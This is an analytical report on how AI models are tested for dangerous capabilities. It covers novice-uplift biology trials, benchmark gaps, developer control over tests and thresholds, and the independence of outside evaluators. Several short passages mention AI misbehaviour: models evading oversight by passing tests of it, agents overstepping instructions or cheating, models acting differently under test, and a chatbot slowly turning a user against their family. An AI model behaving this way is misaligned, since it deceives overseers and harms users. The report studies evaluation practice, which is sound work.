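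The trial also produced information that a quiz could not. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Among those with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who used it more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, they also became less convinced that it was helping them. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Expert-written benchmark questions hide this problem because an expert has already worked out what to ask.

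A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so novices could evidently get useful answers out of them. But models working alone often did better than novices with AI, so the novices did not get everything the models could provide.

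Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice, is probably only part of the explanation for the gap between the studies. In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the trial participants' conversations with AI. It reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that newer models are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial with current models could well have a different result.

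An official in December 2026 should therefore not treat the trial as reassurance about today's models. It compared students working alone, left out the problem of obtaining materials, and was out of date almost at once. One of its researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and proposes running one about every six months to check what results on the quicker benchmarks mean.

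The trial did show that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to what beginners achieve, and it gave forecasters firmer evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. That link is a judgement, but officials need one like it to estimate the size of a danger from a test result.

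### Harms that don't fit in a question

Several risks, including laboratory work and long conversations, involve harm that depends on something outside the model. Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot every evening for three months, and it gradually encourages them to distrust their family. A grader who saw only one of its replies might reasonably mark it as safe. Most benchmarks test one answer to one question at a time, so they can't detect harm that builds up over many exchanges.

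The same model can also be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. If it misreads an instruction, a travel company's chatbot gives a silly answer, but an agent with the password to a company's servers may delete them. The Code's framework calls such circumstances "affordances" and treats them as a third source of risk alongside capabilities and propensities. Prandi and colleagues explain affordances but sort questions only by the other two. This is understandable, because affordances depend on where people use a model and what they connect it to, which no list of questions to the model can cover.

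Other risks appear only when many people or many models are involved. If a model used by 100 million people changes the vote of one in every thousand, it changes 100,000 votes, yet an experiment with 500 people would probably miss an effect that small. Prandi and colleagues also found no questions in the categories covering collusion and conflict between AI systems. Testing for these risks requires several models working together, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating in teams.

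Finally, nobody can write test questions about a danger they haven't thought of. Eriksson and colleagues recall that in 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually output several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive. Presumably it could already do this when it passed its safety tests. This is a good argument for the open-ended testing that the Code requires, although that testing also finds only the problems that testers happen to trigger.

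### What purpose-built tests add

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these criticisms apply to old general-purpose tests and that better ones now exist for particular dangers. They are largely right about tests of capabilities and refusals.

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, checks for unsafe answers on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, which makes it much closer to regulators' concerns than MMLU. But it doesn't measure how useful an unsafe answer would be, so a weak model that offers a nonsensical recipe for a nerve agent fails just as a strong model with a working recipe does. A model that refuses every prompt may still contain dangerous knowledge that a skilled attacker can extract. The first version also uses only single prompts, so it misses slow persuasion and long conversations, and none of its categories covers a model escaping human control.

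COMPL-AI, a suite that European researchers released in 2024, translates the principles of the EU's AI Act into technical requirements and matches them with benchmarks where it can, which makes it easy to see which requirements lack adequate tests. Eriksson and colleagues report that COMPL-AI found only partial tests for privacy, copyright and interpretability (how far people can understand a model's workings). It found practically none for explainability or corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). A company could do well on every available benchmark in such a suite and still have no evidence that its model meets several of the requirements.

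Tests of biology and hacking have improved the most. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks, which use tidy charts and images from scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of real experiments. The new tasks address one weakness that the novice trial exposed, but a model that reads a blurry image correctly must still get a beginner to do the right thing next. Cybersecurity tests have less of this problem because the model can carry out the attack itself. AISI's test on a simulated company network is close to the real task, except that it has no human defenders and no consequences for getting caught.

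Loss of control remains the hardest risk to test. Since Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark coverage of it, OpenAI and Gray Swan have partly closed the gap with tests of whether agents overstep their instructions or cheat. But testing whether a model evades oversight is a form of oversight, so the models best at evading it are also the most likely to pass.

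## What happens when developers choose, write and report the tests

Some gaps in testing persist because the company that trains a model usually also decides how to test it. For example, a developer may want to know before a launch whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Its staff pick three tests from the dozens available and write a fourth. They run all four, compare the scores with a danger threshold in the company's policy, and describe two of the results in the launch documents. The company has controlled five steps: choosing the tests, writing them, running them, setting the pass mark and deciding what to publish. Any of these can bias the result, even when everyone involved is honest.

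### Choosing the tests

Developers usually announce a new model with a selection of benchmark scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most frequently highlighted appeared in 24.5%. A customer comparing two companies' models may therefore find few scores in common.

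Some of this variety is harmless. The sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, and the maker of a speech model has no reason to report a programming score. But choosing tests freely can also make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose two companies' models are equally good, and their scores on any one benchmark differ only by chance, typically by about 2 points. If one company compares the models on 40 benchmarks and reports the ten results most favorable to its own, it will almost certainly lead on all ten, by about 2.5 points on average. Its competitor could do the same with a different ten, and every number in both announcements would be correct.

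Developers also choose how to categorize a test. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. Others presented it as a test of "reasoning" or of the skills of AI agents, and xAI changed the benchmark's label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Published criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop developers from reporting it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with the scientific literature. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's announcements came after that estimate. The exam was new in 2025, so its use would probably have grown anyway, but developers could have stopped reporting it or added a warning.

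### Writing and paying for them

Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks they used on their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Of the people who published benchmarks in 2025, 49.3% worked in industry, 33.0% in universities and 0.1% in government. Baack and colleagues see a decline in independent benchmarks, but their evidence for a trend is limited because they looked at one year of announcements and compared newer benchmarks only with older ones that developers still used.

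A company's own test can favour its model without anyone intending it. Staff write tasks about the problems they have been working on, which are often the problems they have trained the model to solve. They try out draft questions on the models available to them and may drop a question as unfair when their own model fails it for a trivial reason, but nobody does the same for a competitor's model.

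A developer can gain similar influence by paying for a test that others write. The best-known dispute concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and the next month OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

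Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a "holdout" set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

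The critics complained about consent as well as bias. Most of the mathematicians thought that only Epoch would use their work, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In reply, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. He defended the benchmark on the grounds that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, that its employees had publicly called the set "strongly held out", and that developers benefit from having tests their models haven't seen. Epoch added that a benchmark of this quality is expensive, and that it had approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI.

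Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company that keeps a promise not to train on them can still use the answers to choose between versions of a model, tune the test setup or decide when a model is ready to announce. Outsiders also could not check whether OpenAI kept its promise, and the holdout set is a weak check because it is so small. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 15% on the other 50, the 10-point gap would be within the margin of error of about 11 points.

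Epoch has since become much more open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. It also records that Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%) in June 2026. So many errors suggest that exclusive access also makes mistakes harder to catch, because hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could check the answers.

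### Running them

Two developers can run the same benchmark and produce scores that aren't comparable. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its later models on all 500. It averaged the score over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the tasks. A model that solves 80% of those 477 could score from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how it does on the other 23.

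Developers can have good technical reasons to leave tasks out, but their staff also tend to look harder for faults when they dislike a result. Suppose a model solves each task 80% of the time. Its testers suspect a technical glitch in a quarter of the failures and rerun those tasks, but they never recheck a success. Even if there were no glitches, the score would rise from 80% to 84%. On a test of dangerous abilities, where staff want the model to fail, the same habit would lower the score.

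Outside evaluations can repeat such errors. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR had ten business days with the model and ran a small number of tests itself, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR would have had little chance of spotting a systematic mistake in how Anthropic ran those benchmarks. It disclosed this limitation, and it also disclosed that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

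### Setting the pass mark

Developers describe the tests and risks of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 assesses whether AI is accelerating AI research to a dangerous degree. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic concluded the model had not met the relevant threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

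Anthropic wrote the threshold itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. The company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than, for example, an increase in computing power.

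Benchmarks can supply part of the answer. Anthropic has an index called AECI, its own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. If the index rose by 10 points a year in the past and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. Getting from there to a verdict takes a series of judgements:

1. Someone has to choose the earlier period and the models to include. A slow year in the baseline makes the present look faster.
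2. Someone has to decide how the index should treat tasks of different difficulty. When METR analysed AECI during its embedded assessment in October, different assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
3. Someone has to work out how much of the acceleration AI caused. Nobody can repeat the past year without AI, so this depends heavily on interviews, staff surveys and indirect evidence.
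4. Someone has to predict the next models, since the threshold also covers progress that the company only expects. No one can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

A threshold of 2 lies well inside the range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the index cannot show whether the company is above or below it. The published verdict is therefore mostly a judgement informed by measurements. The day after the date on the system card, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card was about one model and the filing was about the company's research as a whole. But an official who had read only the card could easily have thought the company was still below its own threshold.

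A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic believes its models may give significant help to such people but do not meet the new threshold, so the rewording affects the verdict even if no test score changes. A reasonable argument for the change is that "significantly help" is vague and could cover a good textbook. That argument would be more convincing if someone other than the developer had approved the change.

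Readers can at least see Anthropic's doubts. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "CCL not reached" (CCL stands for "critical capability level"). From the label alone, a reader can't tell whether the model is just below the level or far below it.

### Deciding what to publish

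None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in launch announcements was about safety, bias or other social harms. None tested, for instance, whether a model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Developers usually publish safety results in system cards, which the study left out. The count therefore covers only what companies advertise, but these announcements affect what customers and journalists pay attention to, and a company gains little publicity from doing well on a test that its announcement doesn't mention.

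Companies also decide how to word their findings. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had also read the private version of the report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

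According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was slightly below 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement that the factor was "not yet" 2 wasn't false, but it gave readers a misleading impression of how far away the threshold was, because the central estimate was 1.97 and the uncertainty was large. The company did think this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and SiliconANGLE reported that the public version warned that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

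| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the "twice as fast" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not met, with less confidence than before |
| August | Private version of the report | Probably just below it, but plausibly above |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The mid-July models had plausibly crossed it |
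| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, based on expected models and the overall rate of progress |

This was an outside correction, because readers learned something important that the public report had left out. It is less clear whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Before METR published anything, Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, so it presumably knew METR's conclusions before the public did.

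METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that staff surveys are a poor way to measure such effects, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR published one version of the review that assessed the report as it stood and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, which suggests that reviewers can get a developer to reconsider a weak argument.

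Both corrections depended on the developer's cooperation. METR could compare the public and private reports only because Anthropic had shared them. METR's companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The correction to the August report also took nearly three months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web noted that it had not.

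### Why developers should do much of the testing

Developers have good reasons to run tests themselves. They can test a model during training, when it is easiest to fix, and they can test models that outsiders may never see. In the August report, Anthropic revealed that it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best released model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outside evaluator would have needed an invitation to test the model or learn that it existed.

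A developer's staff also know how to get the best performance from their model. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by enabling two settings that an outside evaluator with a week to finish testing might not have tried.

Some tests need material that a company can't safely hand out, such as details of unfixed software flaws or records of its own research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. His argument is partly commercial and partly about safety, since anyone worried about fast progress should not want to release details that could speed it up.

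Developers can build tests that nobody else could. OpenAI, for example, could draw on its own records of the Hugging Face break-in when it built its test for overstepping targets. Companies also find and admit some of their own mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after checking the tasks itself. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic reports but changed his mind because the company volunteered new and sometimes alarming information.

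These are strong arguments for letting developers run tests and write some of them, but much weaker ones for letting developers set the pass mark. An engineer who understands a model better than anyone has no special authority on how much danger the public should accept. The need for secrecy can justify some omissions, such as a list of software flaws, but Anthropic could have told the public in August that it had plausibly crossed its threshold without revealing how its research worked. And a company that volunteers bad news this year can stop next year if its competitors don't volunteer theirs.

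### What partial remedies would fix

The simplest remedy is a reporting standard under which developers would list every test they had run on a model, including those that went badly, along with each test's setup and number of tasks and attempts. In the example of 40 benchmarks, readers would see the 30 that the company had left out, and its lead would disappear. This would take little extra work, because the company already has the results. But outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete unless someone inspects the company's records.

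Developers could also commit to their tests in advance, as medical researchers do when they register the main outcome of a trial before it starts. A company would name the tests, the setup and the score that counts as dangerous before it saw any results. This would stop it from picking the most flattering tests or moving a threshold as a model approached it. But a strict commitment would sometimes make a company keep using a useless test. By August, for example, Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability had saturated. A better rule would allow changes but require the company to report results under both the old and new versions for a time. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to publish separate verdicts for "significantly help" and "functionally substitute".

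An outside organisation could run a developer's secret test on several companies' models and keep the test secret by publishing only the scores. This would show whether the developer's own result can be reproduced and whether the test favours the company that wrote it. If OpenAI's model led by 8 points on OpenAI's tests but by only 1 point on everyone else's, customers would have reason to distrust the 8-point lead. However, if a test measures the wrong thing, rerunning it would produce the same misleading score.

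Laboratories can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them. But each company also has a reason to be lenient, because the other may test its next model, and both gain if the public believes that the industry can regulate itself. Competitors are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models, so such tests may come too late to affect a launch.

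A developer could adopt all four remedies and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Committing to a pass mark in advance makes it harder to change later, but the developer can still choose one that is far too lenient.

### A measurement system inside the industry

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that better tests leave the underlying problem unsolved. The people who produce the measurements work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build the models, yet regulators use the measurements as if they came from outside the AI industry. The essay starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It concludes that every test of AI will lose its value under enough pressure, so an institution that merely replaces worn-out tests will always be behind.

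Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. The company had adapted to the test rather than to the purpose of the regulation. Gasser and colleagues cite this as a warning and think AI carries a greater risk, because a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to.

Their other example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. The contractor had tested the mirror with badly calibrated instruments, and there was no effective independent check. Repeating the measurement with the same faulty instrument would only have made people more confident in the wrong answer. The case shows what can go wrong when a developer honestly runs its own tests. It isn't really an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody at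 NASA or the contractor was trying to cheat.

Gasser and colleagues want institutions whose main job is to evaluate the benchmarks themselves. They propose regular independent reviews of whether a benchmark still measures what it is meant to measure, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses under which a benchmark expires unless someone revalidates it. They would also investigate why a test failed before replacing it. For example, if models' scores rise but real-world results don't, the difference is evidence of how developers are responding to the test.

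The essay describes models as adapting to an evaluation as it happens, but a model normally doesn't change during a benchmark. Developers change it afterwards, by training it further or choosing between versions, so a regulator can examine their decisions. The essay's claim that all tests inevitably decay is also stronger than the evidence supports, because nearly half of the oldest benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample could still separate the best models.

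But the main point stands, and it applies to outside evaluators as well as to developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its evaluations and research depend on the model access and free use that the companies provide. Having several evaluators therefore helps only if they don't all depend on the same companies. Gasser and colleagues concede that no existing institution can do the job they describe, and leave it to other scholars to work out what form one should take.

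## What makes an outside evaluator independent

An outside evaluator can correct what a developer reports about itself, as METR did in November 2026, but readers have to trust that the developer didn't shape the correction. An evaluator is independent if the developer has no financial, managerial or operational influence over it. Hardly any evaluator of unreleased models fully meets this definition, because only the developer can give it access to them. Independence is easier to judge in parts, by asking who appoints the evaluator, who pays it, who manages the work, who controls the text, and what personal or commercial ties exist.

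### How a developer can influence an evaluator

Who chooses the evaluator matters even when every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each estimate how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, and their estimates typically miss the true rate by about 10 points because their methods differ. If the developer can predict which evaluator will give the lowest estimate and always hires that one, the estimate it gets will be about 12 points too low on average, and the evaluator may not know why it was hired.

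Someone other than the company under examination can choose the evaluator. ISAE 3000 is an international standard that accountants use to examine things other than financial statements. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the standard separates the party responsible for the thing under examination from the practitioner who examines it and from the "engaging party" who commissions the work. The engaging party can be the company, a regulator or a third party.

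The company that develops an AI model usually evaluates it or chooses who does. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they selected. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes such as AISI also test models.

An evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if nobody mentions the contract. Free use of the developer's models can have the same effect, because the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for it.

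A developer can also influence the result by setting the terms of the work, for instance by allowing ten days for a test that needs thirty or by leaving its riskiest system out of the contract. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may then mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is sound.

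An evaluator that is independent in every other way can lose that independence if the developer controls the text of its report. A developer has a fair reason to remove a customer's name or details of an unfixed security flaw. But if it could also rewrite the conclusions, the report would in effect be the developer's own assessment.

An evaluator's ties to the developer are the hardest part of independence to list completely. Someone on the evaluation team may own shares in the developer, hope for a job there or live with one of its engineers, and their employer may sell the developer other products or services. Nearly every evaluator of unreleased models also hopes to be invited to test again.

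### The evaluators' own rules

Some evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations founded and chaired by the non-profit evaluator Transluce, has a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The standard dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has based its own principles on AEF-1.

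*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes AEF-1's main clauses on independence. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Evaluators must also state whether anyone on the team is employed by the developer or one of its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. AEF-1 therefore forbids control by the developer but mostly deals with weaker ties through disclosure.

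Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in these clauses:

- The question about employment covers only the present, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" with a job offer from the developer in hand, or a month after leaving it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
- The ban on control covers the company under evaluation but not its competitors. OpenAI chose the research company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would make Goodfire disclose it but would not rule out the work.
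- No checklist question would catch an evaluator whose sister holds shares in the developer, or whose main donor does.
- Nothing in the standard removes the pressure to give a favourable verdict in order to keep access.

Because of the first gap, METR's checklist recorded "no" for simultaneous employment even though one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. The answer was correct, and METR voluntarily disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, but a less scrupulous evaluator might not have. Adding a question about the past four years and any job talks would be easy.

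The last gap is much harder to close with a checklist. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but all its competitors could disclose the same thing, so the disclosure would not help readers judge the verdict.

The Forum went further in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. The letter sets five conditions:

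1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
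4. Companies cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data.

The letter's first condition is that AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. An ordinary fee is not forbidden. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work if companies followed the letter's advice. This is a reason to read it critically, but the first condition would also bar those organisations from other significant business with the companies they evaluate, which makes a financial motive less likely.

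Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's own members are independent. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund many of the evaluators, and how staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the AI companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups.

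The comparison shows why the public might distrust such evaluators, but not which way they would be biased. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if an evaluator is lenient. But the same donor may fund evaluations out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator trying to please them might exaggerate a danger. In either case, readers have reason to want the funding disclosed.

### How the EU would score evaluators

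The AI Office wants more than evaluators' promises about their own conduct. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use independent evaluators before release, with some exceptions, so officials must be able to judge whether an evaluator is good enough. On 15 July 2026 the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, contains its response to their comments.

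The proposal is to score evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators need knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the skills to assess systemic risk. They must also be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence" to count as independent. The experts were positive overall, but raised concerns and suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes its answers as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

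Scores suit the problem better than a simple yes or no, because a developer's influence over an evaluator comes in degrees. But adding the scores for qualification and independence together could hide a serious weakness in one of them. On scales from 0 to 10, a brilliant evaluator that depends heavily on the developer might get 9 for qualification and 3 for independence, while a competent and fairly independent one gets 6 for each. Both average 6, yet the first could be skilled enough to find a serious danger and too dependent to report it. If officials required a minimum score on each scale, a high score on one couldn't make up for a very low score on the other.

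The minimum standard the AI Office sets for evaluators would also affect a loophole in the Code, which lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A higher standard makes this exception easier to claim, so it works only if enough evaluators can meet it. If the standard is too low, a developer could satisfy the Code with a weak or dependent evaluator.

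The workshop dealt with evaluators that developers bring in themselves. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) places the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own tests outside the workshop's scope. The Office selected participants partly for their experience of evaluating such models. Few other people know enough to help, but established evaluators may prefer criteria that they already meet.

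A separate workshop on embedded evaluators will take place in January 2027. In another *Call for participants* notice, published on 27 November, the European Commission asks whether evaluators should have public grades and whether a regulator should award them. It also asks when a developer may redact a report, and about "cooling-off periods" between jobs and regularly replacing individual evaluators. The last two would address weaknesses that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, but so far the Commission has only raised them as questions.

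### American promises to hire auditors

In the United States, companies have promised outside evaluation, but there is no official definition of a qualified evaluator. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response.

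The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

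These commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review, with no end date, by a firm that helped design its safeguards. It would then have kept its promise, as would a company that invited three unpaid research groups to examine everything.

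Legislators and campaigners have other models to choose from. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys ideas from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. The centre, a civil liberties group that belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, describes the main types in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). They differ most in who would have power over the evaluator:

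| Type of proposal | Who would examine the AI system | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of particular uses, such as hiring | An outside auditor | The company picks a lenient auditor |
| Certification | One of several "independent verification organisations" | They compete for customers by being lenient |
| A single testing body | One independent or semi-independent organisation | Everything depends on who governs and funds it |
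| Approval before release | A government body | Political pressure |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | The company can withdraw access |

The descriptions of the proposals come from the centre, but the risks in the last column are inferences from how each arrangement would work. None of the five arrangements would completely remove influence over the evaluator. For example, a government body would be least exposed to the developer's influence, but a minister who wanted the country's AI industry to succeed could put pressure on it.

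The centre also warns that a badly designed system can miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even a completely independent auditor cannot report on what the law or contract leaves out.

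### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful test of these criteria because it has brought in two very different evaluators, the non-profit METR and the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The arrangements look like this:

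| Question | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic |
| Who manages the work? | METR, using data and interviews that Anthropic provides | Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business |
| Who controls the text? | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | No published standard |
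| What ties exist? | Social ties, a shared workplace, one evaluator's job talks, indirect links through donors | A wider business partnership |

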